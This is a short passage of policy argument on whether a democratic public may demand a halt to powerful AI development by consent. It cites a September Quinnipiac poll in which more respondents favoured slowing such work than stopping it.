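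Under the argument from consent, if most people in a democracy understood the likely costs of a halt and still refused to let companies take the risk, they would be entitled to one without first proving that its benefits exceeded its costs. Americans have not refused so far, since more respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll wanted to slow work on powerful systems than to stop it.
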